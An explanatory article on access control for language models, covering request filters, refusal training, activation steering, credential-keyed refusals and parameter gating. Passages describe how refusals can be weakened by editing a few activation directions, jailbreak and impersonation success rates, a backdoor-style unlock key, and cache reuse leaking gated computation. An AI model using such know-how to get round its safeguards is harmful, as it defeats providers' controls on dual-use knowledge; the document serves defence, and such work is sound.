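# Controlling which capabilities a request can reach in a language model: parameter gating, refusals and filters

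## How a request passes through a model, and where a capability can be withheld

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run these networks on their own servers and sell access to them. Rauba, Seputis and colleagues observe in *No More, No Less* (2026) that a single access point normally serves all customers, and every request runs on the same weights. Any capability the network has is therefore available, in principle, to every customer.

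A capability is the ability to perform a particular type of task, which researchers measure with a named test. A provider may want to give a capability to one user and withhold it from another. It can do this with three methods, which act at different places along the path from login to answer. It can place a request filter, which is a separate classifier, before or after the model. It can train the model to decline, which is called a refusal. Or it can make the parameters that carry the capability unavailable while the model processes that one request, which is called parameter gating, or a gate for short.

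### Two users, one question

People usually want such control because some knowledge is dual-use, meaning the same facts can serve protection or harm. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit security organisation, gives a biological example in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026). Software that estimates how deadly an emerging virus is, or how easily it spreads between people, helps vaccine developers but could also help someone design a more harmful variant.

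Suppose two people ask a model which features of a newly discovered virus determine how readily it spreads between humans. One works at a biosecurity laboratory whose credentials and safety controls the provider has checked, and the other has an anonymous account. The provider wants to answer the laboratory in full and to withhold advanced virology from the anonymous user, who should still get good help with homework, code and letters. The example of the vetted laboratory comes from Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a post on one of the gating methods.

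Providers already sort customers in roughly this way. Under OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, selected institutions can apply for a less restricted service. OpenAI reviews their biosafety and security controls and the intended use, and its models may then give them more detailed answers in dual-use areas. OpenAI still blocks output connected with weaponization for these institutions.

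In computer security, the principle of least privilege means that each user or program gets only the permissions its task requires. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trace the principle to work by Saltzer and Schroeder in 1975. It applies to trusted users as well. The laboratory needs virology but does not need help with breaking into computer networks, so on a strict reading it should get only the first capability. For a language model, Rauba and colleagues propose treating a request's reachable computation as its privilege, meaning everything the model can compute internally under a given gate setting.

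The most direct way to apply the rule would be to train a separate model for each group of users and leave the unwanted material out of its training data. However, four capabilities that can each be on or off give 2⁴ = 16 possible profiles, where a profile is the full set of gate settings that a provider gives to one user. Each profile would need its own model and training run. The models would also need a lot of storage. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) gives the size of one copy of GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, as about 350 gigabytes, and that of a hundred separately adapted copies as 35 terabytes. A model for a small group also uses hardware inefficiently, since it occupies expensive processors while few requests arrive. The methods in this field therefore try to get several profiles out of one model.

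### Before the model runs

When the laboratory's researcher logs in, or the laboratory's software sends its API key (a secret string that identifies a customer's program), the provider's systems look up the account. Permissions attach to this account, user or key, which security engineers call the principal. The lookup produces a record of what the principal may use, such as the model's virology capability. This record counts as trusted metadata because the provider's systems write it and prompt text cannot change it.

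Huang and Singh (2026), in *Policy-Masked Private Experts*, built an access check for one type of model that opens the gate only if the trusted record contains the field allow_private with the logical value true. The check denies access if the record is missing, if "true" is stored as text, if the correct value is under the wrong field name, or if the value is nested inside another record. If the anonymous user types that they work at a biosecurity laboratory, the claim is part of the prompt and has no effect on the check.

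The decision can depend on more than the user's identity. Rauba and colleagues divide the control of a model into signals, an allocator and an enforcer. The signals are whatever the provider measures at the time of the request, such as the user's role or the apparent risk of the question. The allocator is the rule that turns those signals into a setting, and the enforcer applies the setting inside the model. In the two-user example, the signal is the account record, and the allocator sets virology to on for the laboratory and off for everyone else.

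Meanwhile the provider assembles the text that the model will process. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes the system prompt as instructions that the provider silently places before the user's text. Software then splits the combined text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary.

The provider can first intervene here, using an input filter. This is a classifier, separate from the main model, that blocks requests in forbidden categories. If it blocks the anonymous user's question, the main model never processes it. The provider can apply a different filter, or a looser threshold, to the laboratory's requests.

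### Inside the forward pass

If the request goes through, the model performs a forward pass, which is one calculation from the input tokens to a prediction of the next token. The calculation multiplies and adds two sorts of numbers. Parameters, or weights, are fixed by training and are the same for every request. Activations are the intermediate results, which depend on the text. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a prompt changes the activations but not the weights. A cleverly written request can therefore draw different behaviour out of the same parameters.

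Nearly all current models are transformers. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe the design in their next chapter as a stack of layers that each token passes through, carrying a list of numbers called its vector. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and vectors of 16,384 numbers. Each layer has two main parts, attention and a feedforward network. Each part takes the token's vector as input and adds its result back to the vector. The running total is called the residual stream. Because each result is added, if gating stops a part from contributing, the vector still has the same number of entries and the later layers can still run.

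Attention moves information between tokens. For every token, three matrices of parameters produce a query, a key and a value, which are themselves vectors. The layer takes the dot product of the current token's query with the key of each token up to and including the current one, and divides by the square root of the key's length. A function called softmax then turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one. The output is the sum of the values in those proportions:

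aᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ, with αᵢⱼ = softmax(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d)

In the virology question, attention is how the vector for "it" can take up information from the word "virus" earlier in the sentence. (A real layer runs many such calculations, or heads, side by side, and one more matrix combines their results.)

The feedforward network, often called the MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, processes each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix to make it longer, sets negative entries to zero or applies a similar function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to restore the original length. In the original 2017 transformer, the vector went from 512 numbers to 2,048 and back.

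A gate makes chosen parameters in this stack unavailable to the forward pass of one request, while other requests on the same server can still use them. The provider first needs a group of parameters it can separate from the rest, and two existing designs provide such a group.

### Mixture-of-experts layers

The first design replaces the single MLP block in a layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and runs only a few of them for each token. A small set of parameters called the router decides which. In the notation of Li (2026), in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, the router gives expert i a score sᵢ for the current token, and the layer keeps the k experts with the highest scores (top-k selection). It then adds their weighted outputs to the token's vector x:

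y = x + Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x), with gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

where both sums run over the selected experts only.

Take a layer with four experts and k = 2, and pretend that each expert's output is a single number.

| Expert | Router score | Output if run | Weight, all four available | Weight, expert 1 unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 10 | 0.73 | – |
| 2 | 1.0 | 20 | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 5 | does not run | 0.38 |
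| 4 | −1.0 | 8 | does not run | does not run |

When all four experts are available, the layer selects experts 1 and 2 and adds 0.73 × 10 + 0.27 × 20, about 12.7, to the stream. If the provider removes expert 1 from the list before the selection, the layer runs experts 2 and 3 instead and adds about 14.3, without using expert 1's parameters.

Real layers are much larger. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 61 layers, each with 384 routed experts and one shared expert that always runs. Six of the routed experts, under 2%, run for any one token, so the model uses about 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters at a time. In the first three layers, a fixed formula picks the experts from the token's number, without scoring them. Li lists higher ratios for two other models: 8 of 128 experts for the largest Qwen3 model and 4 of 128 for GPT-OSS-120B.

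The word "expert" is a little misleading, because ordinary training doesn't require any expert to specialise in a subject that a person would recognise, such as virology. It rewards good predictions and, usually, an even spread of work across the experts. Li makes the related point that an even load is little evidence that knowledge has divided usefully. A provider that wants to be able to switch off a virology expert has to train one on purpose.

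### Low-rank adapters

The second design leaves the model's matrices alone and adds a small correction beside them. Hu and colleagues introduced it as Low-Rank Adaptation, or LoRA, a cheap way to specialise a large model. Let W be one of the model's weight matrices, with d rows and k columns. Training leaves W frozen and adjusts two thin matrices, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and k columns, where the rank r is small. The layer's output becomes

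h = Wx + BAx

For example, let r = 1, let W have rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), and let the input be x = (1, 3), so that Wx = (2, 3). Let A be the single row (0.5, 0.5) and B the single column (1, −1). Then Ax = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, and multiplying B by 2 gives BAx = (2, −2). With the adapter on, the output is Wx + BAx = (4, 1). With the adapter off, the output is (2, 3), exactly what the original model computes.

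In this small example, A and B together hold four numbers, as many as W, so they save no space. For a square matrix with 12,288 rows, the width of GPT-3, W has about 151 million entries, while A and B at rank 4 have about 98,000 in total. Hu and colleagues adapted two of the attention matrices in each layer of GPT-3 at this rank, and the adapter took up 35 megabytes. A hundred such adapters and their shared model take up about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies.

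An operator can add BA into W once, in advance, which takes no extra time per request but changes the matrix for everyone using that copy. Alternatively, the operator can keep BA separate and decide for each request in a batch whether to include it. A server that handles requests from the laboratory and the anonymous user in the same batch needs the second method.

A provider can also gate parameters other than experts and adapters. Roland and colleagues add removable modules to the MLP blocks during the model's initial training. Rauba and colleagues lower the rank of the model's own matrices for a given request.

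### From scores to an answer

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's vector by one more matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a model given "So long and thanks for" might assign "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The server samples one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next token, so a five-hundred-token answer takes about five hundred forward passes.

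After its first training on general text, a model goes through further training on example requests with suitable replies, and the provider can include dangerous requests to which the suitable reply is to decline. That training adjusts the parameters so that a polite refusal becomes the likely continuation of a question like the anonymous user's. The model produces the refusal in this loop, token by token, like any other answer, and the parameters behind the capability remain available throughout. If the refusal is to depend on who is asking, the provider can state the user's status in the system prompt, which is part of the text the model processes.

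The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change when a new token is added, so the server stores them in a key-value cache and runs only the new token through the model. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (2023) describes a common way to organise this cache, in blocks that each hold the keys and values of a fixed number of tokens. The cache can also be kept after the request ends. DeepSeek-AI stores cached entries on disk so that a later request that begins with the same text can reuse them instead of computing them again.

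Reusing stored keys and values can undermine access control. Suppose the laboratory's request runs with the virology parameters on. In every layer above those parameters, the stored keys and values depend on what the parameters computed. If the anonymous user then sends the same opening text and the server reuses the stored entries, that user's request receives results from parameters it should not reach. Huang and Singh label each cache with the policy under which the model filled it, and their system rejects any reuse across policies before the model runs.

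The last point of control comes after the model generates text and before the user sees it. An output filter is again a separate classifier, but it examines the answer, so it can catch a dangerous reply to a question that looked innocent. Anthropic lists input and output classifiers and refusal training as its current safeguards. If the answer passes, the server delivers it. Many assistants also search databases or run programs while preparing an answer, and these have their own permissions. A gate on the model's virology parameters does not stop the anonymous user's request from retrieving a virology paper through a search tool, so Huang and Singh require separate authorization for tools and retrieval systems.

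## Refusal training and request filters: what they stop and what still runs

Providers today rely on refusals and request filters, two safeguards that leave the model's parameters available. Providers can apply either one differently to a laboratory than to an anonymous user, without gating parameters.

### How a model learns to refuse

Refusal training usually starts from pairs of replies to the same request. For a question about dangerous virology, the provider marks a refusal as the preferred reply and a detailed answer as the rejected one. For a homework question it does the reverse, since a model that only ever saw refusals rewarded would learn to refuse everything. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *SudoLM*, describe a common way to train on such pairs, called direct preference optimization. It compares the model in training, f, with a frozen copy from before this stage, f₀, and minimises

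L = −log σ( β log [f(y₊|x) / f₀(y₊|x)] − β log [f(y₋|x) / f₀(y₋|x)] )

Here x is the request, y₊ the preferred reply and y₋ the rejected one, and f(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to a reply. The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how far the model may drift from the frozen copy. At the start the model and the frozen copy are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, about 0.69. If training makes the refusal ten times as likely and the detailed answer a tenth as likely, then with β = 0.1 the expression in the brackets rises to 0.46 and the loss falls to 0.49.

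The loss depends only on the probabilities of the two replies, so it doesn't push the model to forget virology. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, likewise describes safety training as keeping the capability and teaching the model to use it selectively, according to how legitimate a request seems. The model has to judge legitimacy from the request and the conversation so far, most of which the user wrote.

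### Where refusal sits in the network

Researchers have looked for refusal inside the network by comparing its activations on harmful requests that the model refuses and harmless ones that it answers. They average the residual-stream vectors for each set and subtract one average from the other. They call the result a refusal direction. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) studies this direction.

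In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) computed such a direction for Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, and added it to the activations at every token, a method called activation steering. Fewer attempts to elicit harmful answers succeeded, but the model also refused more harmless requests. Its scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics barely changed.

Training a very small set of parameters has a similar effect. Lowet and Kurzeja trained rank-4 adapters on about 18,000 synthetic documents, mostly advice and short stories, in which an AI follows written ethical principles. These adapters made the model harder to misuse, even though the documents contained no harmful requests. The comparison documents were generated from a handbook about careful work that had no ethical content. Adapters trained on them made the model easier to misuse, so refusal can weaken even when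 the training material is harmless.

But several separate directions seem to influence whether a model helps with something harmful. Lowet and Kurzeja also trained steering vectors on the ethical documents and subtracted the effect of vectors trained on the comparison set. In conversations where an attacker worked towards a harmful answer over several turns, this improved the model's resistance more than three times as much as the refusal direction did. The trained vectors had no component along the refusal direction. The experiments covered models with at most eight billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the largest ones.

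If refusal does depend on a few directions while the capability is spread over many more parameters, a provider can adjust refusal with little compute, even for a single request. This is also a weakness, because anyone else who can change the weights or activations could reduce refusals without reteaching the model virology. Customers who only send text to a provider's server can't change either.

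### Classifiers around the model

A request filter also needs training, but its task is simpler. The provider collects texts that belong to a forbidden category and texts that don't, and trains the classifier to give the forbidden ones higher scores. It then chooses a threshold above which the system blocks a request. A lower threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. Anthropic named its system Constitutional Classifiers after the written rules, or constitution, that language models use to generate the training examples.

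Input filters can check much more than the latest message. Anthropic's classifiers check everything the model reads, including stored memory, files and web search results, according to *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (van de Meer, 2026), a post on a private German security blog that cites Anthropic's help pages. A document the user has never opened can therefore trigger a block.

van de Meer ran into these filters while working in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A classifier put the session in the category "cyber", the system broke off the answer from Claude Opus 5.5, and an older model, Opus 4.8, continued instead. By then Opus 5.5 had already computed part of an answer, which is normal for a check that acts during generation. Switching to a weaker model is a softer response than a refusal, since the user still gets some help.

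Anthropic's classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%, according to Blockchain.News' *Anthropic Reports Classifiers Cut Claude Jailbreak Rate from 86% to 4.4%* (2026). Anthropic also reported higher running costs, more refusals of harmless requests and two remaining types of attack. The 4.4% is an average over test attempts, so a persistent attacker could have a higher chance of eventually succeeding.

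### Teaching the model to check permissions

The simplest way to make refusals depend on the user is to describe the user's permissions in the prompt. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works on two collections of database questions, Spider and BIRD. The researchers gave each database four roles, ranging from full access to access to only a few harmless tables. If the role allowed a question, the model had to translate it into SQL, the standard language for database queries. Otherwise, it had to reply "Access Denied". An ordinary program worked out the correct decision in every case, so the researchers could score the models exactly.

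They compared three designs. In the first, one model read the role and the question and decided alone. In the second, one model wrote the query and another checked it against the policy. For the third, they fine-tuned a model with LoRA on Spider examples that included the roles. The scores below are F1 for refusal, which combines the share of refusals that were correct with the share of forbidden requests that the model refused. A perfect score is 1.

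| Design | Mistral-7B, Spider | Mistral-7B, BIRD | Llama 3.1 8B, Spider | Llama 3.1 8B, BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model decides from the prompt | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| A second model checks the query | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Fine-tuned on Spider | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.65 |

Fine-tuning worked best on the kind of data the models had trained on and lost most of its advantage on the other collection. The separate check carried over better, but it did not always help. On Spider, GPT-4o-mini with worked examples in its prompt scored 0.83 without a checker and 0.78 with one. Every design scored lower with longer policies. On BIRD, the design with a checker fell from 0.90 for short policies to 0.69 for long ones.

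In the first and third designs, the model infers the decision from the prompt, and in the third it has also learned how to make that decision. In the second, another language model makes the decision and imposes it on the model that writes the query, but that other model can be wrong. For SQL, a provider could instead use the program that produced the correct answers. No such program exists for open-ended questions about virology, so a provider might accept a less reliable judge.

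Liu and colleagues' SudoLM recognises a credential instead of reading a policy. The credential is a secret key of ten random tokens, which an authorized user's software places in the system prompt. The training pairs are the ones described above, except that the preferred reply to a question about restricted knowledge is the detailed answer if the key is present and the refusal if it is absent. Liu and colleagues compare the key to a backdoor trigger, a hidden phrase that switches a model into a different behaviour, used here for a good purpose.

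In the main test, the restricted subject was medicine. A version built on Llama 3 8B correctly chose whether to answer or refuse in 99.8% of cases, compared with 60% for a model that always answered. In another test, the researchers first taught the models facts about invented authors, then restricted questions about a tenth of them. Accuracy was between 94.8% and 98.1%, but a model that answered everything would have scored 90.9% because most questions were unrestricted.

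SudoLM trains the permission check into the model's weights, so changing the key means training again. Anyone who obtains the key gets access, and the method has only two access levels, with and without the key. Liu and colleagues tried ten random wrong keys at each of three lengths, and the models refused every time. These thirty trials show that casual guessing fails, but they are too few to support the paper's stronger conclusion that only an exact match can ever unlock access.

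### Steering activations by permission

Activation steering can take the permission out of the prompt. The server looks up what the user may see and changes the model's activations accordingly, while the weights stay frozen. In *PERMIT*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first gave models the same question under different permissions and measured how the activations shifted. In Qwen2.5-7B, whose activation vectors have 3,584 numbers, 13 directions accounted for 80% of the variation in these shifts.

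PERMIT therefore changes the activations only within a small set of directions. A trained matrix R picks out those directions from the vector h, a small trained function ψₖ for permission level k adjusts the result, and the system adds the difference back:

h′ = h + α Rᵀ(ψₖ(Rh) − Rh)

Suppose R selects a single direction, the vector's component along it is 3, and the function for this user's permission would change it from 3 to 1. With a strength α of 0.5, the system adds 0.5 × (1 − 3) = −1 along that direction, so the component becomes 2. The rest of the vector stays the same.

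Sun and colleagues tested PERMIT on medical, financial and other hospital records, with four levels of access for each of four job roles. The model had the full record in its context and was supposed to reveal only the permitted fields. With no access control, Qwen2.5-7B leaked restricted information in 97% of cases. Stating the rules in the system prompt reduced this to 42%, and PERMIT reduced it to 2.5%. Llama 3.1 8B leaked in 97% of cases with no access control, 9% with the rules in the prompt and 0% with PERMIT. When users tried to talk Llama into ignoring the rules, it leaked in 14% of cases with the rules in the prompt and 1% with PERMIT.

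The restricted information in this test was in the document the model was reading. A hospital could protect it more simply by deleting the forbidden fields before the record reaches the model. The results therefore provide little evidence about withholding a capability the model acquired in training, such as virology.

In *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) steer a model without training it. For each department of an imaginary company, they average the activations from a few sample questions to get an anchor, a typical vector for that department's permissions. When a request arrives, the system measures how far its activations are from the anchor of the user's department at several layers and turns these distances into a risk score. It leaves low-risk requests alone and refuses high-risk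 ones. For requests in between, it pushes the activations towards the anchor of the user's department and away from those of the other departments.

The threshold is set to let 95% of authorized requests through untouched, so about 5% are steered or refused. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Attackers who posed as someone with more access succeeded in 8 to 10% of attempts, compared with 28 to 31% when the system prompt stated the policy. The main measure of ordinary leaks counted restricted terms in the answers, so it could miss a secret the model paraphrased.

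Both steering methods set the user's permission outside the prompt, so a false claim in the prompt can't change it. The effect of steering on a particular answer is still statistical, and Zhang and colleagues' method also relies on a statistical judgement of whether a request is risky.

### Access tiers in use

The large providers vary access mainly by changing filters or by offering separate models. Under the program announced in Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (October 2026), approved security professionals can use the company's most capable models with "reduced blocking classifiers". Anthropic's generally available models block most security work. One of them, Opus 5.5, is also part of the program, so the public and a verified security team can use the same model behind different filters.

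Anthropic's help page for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*, sets out three tiers. In the table, penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses, and an exploit is a program that uses such a weakness.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
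| Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testing, developing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorized testing of critical infrastructure, research on the most severe techniques | Organisations | Up to 25 |

Individuals prove their identity with a government ID. Red teams, which imitate attackers to test an organisation's defences, must also show evidence of their work or qualifications. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government. On Anthropic's API, an administrator assigns a tier to a workspace, which is a separate area of the customer's account. In large companies on the Enterprise plan, the administrator assigns it to a role. Anthropic advises customers to keep each tier in its own workspace or role and give it only to people who need it, following the principle of least privilege. Approved users may still have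 permitted work refused or blocked.

OpenAI's program for biology relies more on separate models. *Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) presents a model specialised in biology and drug discovery. An organisation can get access if it does legitimate research with a clear public benefit, has controls against misuse, and restricts the model to approved users in a secure environment. *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes the two tiers into which OpenAI has since divided the service. Discovery is for everyday scientific work and has stricter monitoring, while Research includes the newer GPT-6 Rosalind Research. Each tier has its own biological safeguards, and approval for Discovery doesn't include Research. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a related OpenAI program that gives vetted partners advanced models for work on defences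 against biological threats.

These arrangements depend on customers configuring their accounts correctly. In ChatGPT workspaces with custom roles, a user can hold several roles, and OpenAI warns that one role can still grant access to Rosalind when another has it switched off. To remove someone's access, an administrator has to check all of that person's roles.

Providers also restrict access to whole models. OpenAI offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version with a "reduced refusal boundary", only to vetted security users, according to Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits*. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reports that Anthropic limited its Mythos model to partners in Project Glasswing and that OpenAI had a similar scheme called Daybreak. In June 2026 the US government took part in choosing the users. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported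 in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that customers needed government clearance to use GPT-5.6. Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers* (2026) covered restrictions at both companies.

Withholding a whole model is a strong measure because unapproved customers can't send it any requests. But a restriction prompted by worries about cybersecurity also denies them the model's improvements in translation, mathematics and medicine.

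### Tying credentials to content

Wybitul's 2025 proposal would divide access more finely, by subject. It addresses dual-use questions, such as which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. The answer could be an ordinary-looking part of a harmful project. A safety system based only on the text can't distinguish an attacker from a vaccine researcher, so it either refuses the researcher or helps the attacker.

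Under the proposal, experts would first sort sensitive knowledge into categories and decide which credential each one requires. In Wybitul's biology example, basic knowledge is open to everyone, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR require an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. A classifier would categorize the model's output as it is generated, and the system would check whether the user holds the required credential. If not, the system could refuse and tell the user which verification would give access. If the classifier is unsure, the system could let the model continue and log the exchange for review.

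Wybitul argues that a provider can start verifying users without making anyone worse off if it asks for verification only where it would otherwise refuse. A legitimate user who doesn't want to verify is still refused, as before. The argument holds only if the checks keep out nearly everyone who would misuse the answers. Anthropic's requirement that security customers protect their accounts against phishing helps meet this condition, since anyone who steals an account gets its owner's verified access.

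Requiring credentials for material that is now open would burden legitimate users. Wybitul estimates that even if every question about pathogens required verification, only 0.85% of all queries would be affected, compared with the roughly 0.5% that Constitutional Classifiers refuse by mistake. The burden would be uneven, because microbiologists and medical students would meet the check constantly while most people never would. Wybitul also acknowledges that some knowledge may be essential to both harmful and ordinary work, that some countries may not issue the required certificates, and that linking real names to questions creates a risk of surveillance.

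The paper also sketches a version inside the network, in which each category has its own expert module. If the model activated the virology module, an outside mechanism would check whether the user was authorized and stop the model if not. A user who kept the module from activating would lose access to the knowledge stored in it. Wybitul did not build or test this version.

### What these layers do well, and where they fail

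Refusals and filters can make distinctions that don't correspond to any group of parameters. In every tier of its cyber program, Anthropic forbids extortion and any request with a stated malicious intent. Writing an exploit takes the same skill in an authorized test as in a crime, so a provider can't separate the two by switching off parameters. A classifier or the model itself can consider the stated purpose. These methods can also let the anonymous user ask how vaccines work while blocking detailed advice on making a virus more dangerous.

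Wybitul points out that providers can also deploy and revise filters quickly, because filters operate independently of the model. A provider can respond to a new threat by adjusting a threshold or retraining a small classifier, without changing the base model. Changing a trained refusal takes more work. Steering falls between the two, and Lowet and Kurzeja suggest that a provider could increase its strength for a session that looks suspicious.

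The weaknesses of refusals and filters come from the same reliance on judgement. A filter has to be fast, so it is often less capable than the model it monitors, and Wybitul notes that it can miss content the larger model understands. In Lowet and Kurzeja's experiments, system prompt instructions protected the model less as more text separated them from a harmful request, while steering, which acts at every token, remained effective. Even so, Sun and colleagues offer no formal guarantee for PERMIT and recommend using it in addition to ordinary access control.

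Testing can show that failures are rare among the requests tried, but it can't cover every request a user might write.

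## Stopping a computation and stopping an output are different claims

A parameter gate can come with a guarantee that holds for every request, however the user words it. But the guarantee covers the calculations the model can carry out, while a provider usually worries about the text it produces.

### What a gate setting leaves reachable

Rauba and colleagues write θ for the model's parameters and g for the gate setting. The enforcer turns θ into θ(g), the parameters in force for this request. The reachable computation, Reach(g), is everything the model can compute with θ(g) over all possible inputs. Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026), in *Capability-Gated Language Models*, require that turning a control down can only shrink this set:

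if g ≤ g′, then Reach(g) ⊆ Reach(g′)

In the small LoRA example, turning the adapter off changed the output for the input (1, 3) from (4, 1) to (2, 3). No input can then make the layer use the adapter's numbers, but the input (2, 1) now gives (4, 1), because W alone doubles the first number and keeps the second. The gate has removed a calculation, but the layer can still produce the same output from a different input.

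Restricting a model to fewer computations doesn't necessarily lower every test score. When Vanagas and colleagues turned down one control at a time in a 1.7-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose in 383 of 2,016 measurements.

### Three claims about a private module

Huang and Singh added private experts to an existing mixture-of-experts model and trained them on tool use (calling outside programs). They call the original parameters public because every user can reach them. They distinguished three claims that are easy to confuse.

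The claim of non-participation is that no private expert runs for a denied request. Let τ be the trusted authorization, with 0 for deny, and let Exec(T) be the set of modules that run during a request T:

τ = 0 ⇒ Exec(T) ∩ E_priv = ∅

Training isolation means that training the private experts left the public parameters alone. If Θ_opt is the set of parameters that the training program may change, then

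θ_pub ∉ Θ_opt and Δθ_pub = 0

The public parameters still mattered during training, because the private experts learned to work with them. The gradient (the direction in which changing a parameter would reduce the error) may well have been nonzero for the public parameters, but the training program never changed them.

Uplift is the average gain in score S when the gate is open, on a named distribution of tasks D:

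Δ_D = E[S(x, allow) − S(x, public)], with x drawn from D

Each claim can fail while the others hold. The first three rows of the table come from Huang and Singh's experiments. The last is an invented case in which a provider trains the shared attention layers along with the private experts.

| Case | No private module runs under deny | Public parameters unchanged | Score, public → allow |
|---|---|---|---|
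| Private experts, 75 new tool tasks | Yes | Yes | 50.7% → 72.0% |
| Private experts, 160 sealed tasks | Yes | Yes | 15.0% → 14.4% |
| LoRA adapter behind a gate, the same 75 tasks | No, 1,225 adapter calls | Yes, by LoRA's design | 50.7% → 72.0% |
| Experts trained together with shared attention | Yes | No | Could rise |

On the sealed tasks, which Huang and Singh opened only once, the gate worked, but nothing behind it was useful. The adapter was as useful as the private experts on the 75 tasks, and its outputs came back exactly when the gate reopened, but parts of it still ran for denied requests. In the invented case, the gate would hide the experts, but some of what they learned would remain in attention layers that everyone uses.

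The public score on the 75 tasks matters most to a provider that wants to withhold a capability. The model completed 38 of them without any private expert, so a user who is denied access could still complete about half. Huang and Singh warn providers never to market a denial as proof that a user can't elicit the capability. Providers can instead say that the newly added part did not run.

A provider also cannot assume that the public parameters lack knowledge of a subject just because their training data seemed to leave it out. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes an early language model whose training data seemingly contained no French, but researchers could still elicit basic French from it with a suitable prompt.

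Comparing outputs cannot establish whether a private module ran. On the 75 sealed tasks, the denied model and the public model produced identical text. On a set of 100 tasks that included those 75, their text differed in 99 cases, although no private expert had run. Huang and Singh attribute this to numerical and scheduling differences between separate batches, so they rely on logs of which modules ran.

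Non-participation also doesn't limit what authorized users do with their answers. Suppose one customer may use virology and another may not. If the first forwards the second's questions and sends back the replies, the second gets virology answers too. Vanagas and colleagues prove that users who pool outputs in this way do at least as well in each subject as the member who does best in it. When users might collude, the researchers therefore test the combined setting, which gives each control the highest level of access that any of those users has. This is cautious because the proof doesn't show that a group can reach everything the combined setting could compute.

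### Testing answers and testing activations

To find out whether a capability is missing under a given setting, researchers can examine the model's answers or the activations from which it produces them. Vanagas and colleagues define a test for each. Let α be the score from guessing on a set of questions about the restricted subject, and acc(c) the model's accuracy under setting c. The setting achieves behavioural separation with tolerance ε if

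acc(c) ≤ α + ε

Representational separation concerns probes. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read the right answer from the model's activations, here the vector h at the point where the model is about to answer. They declare a class P of probes in advance, and even the best of them must stay close to chance, within a tolerance δ:

max over p in P of acc(p, h) ≤ α + δ

If P includes the model's own final step, which turns h into an answer, representational separation implies behavioural separation with the same tolerance. The final step is then one of the readers in P, so if the best reader gets at most 27% right, the model also gets at most 27% right. Behavioural separation doesn't imply representational separation, because h may still encode the answer along a direction that the final step ignores, or something after that step may change the answer.

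The masking gap measures this difference. Let ε\* and δ\* be the smallest tolerances with which the setting passes each test. Then

μ = δ\* − ε\*

In a hypothetical quiz of 400 virology questions with four options each, α is 25% and an ungated model gets 70% right. One provider adds an output filter that replaces the model's answer with a random letter, and another closes a gate inside the model.

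| | Answers correct | Best probe correct | ε\* | δ\* | Masking gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 25% | 67% | 25 − 25 = 0 | 67 − 25 = 42 | 42 points |
| Gate | 25% | 27% | 25 − 25 = 0 | 27 − 25 = 2 | 2 points |

Users of the two services would see equally useless answers, but the activations in the filtered service still carry most of the model's knowledge. With the gate, the probe gets 108 questions right. Guessing would get 100 on average, with a standard deviation of about 9, so the probe's result is hard to distinguish from luck.

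A score far below the chance level of 25% would be a worse result than 25% itself, because a model that picks the right letter only 5% of the time must be identifying it in order to avoid it. When Vanagas and colleagues search for good gate settings, they give no credit for pushing accuracy below chance.

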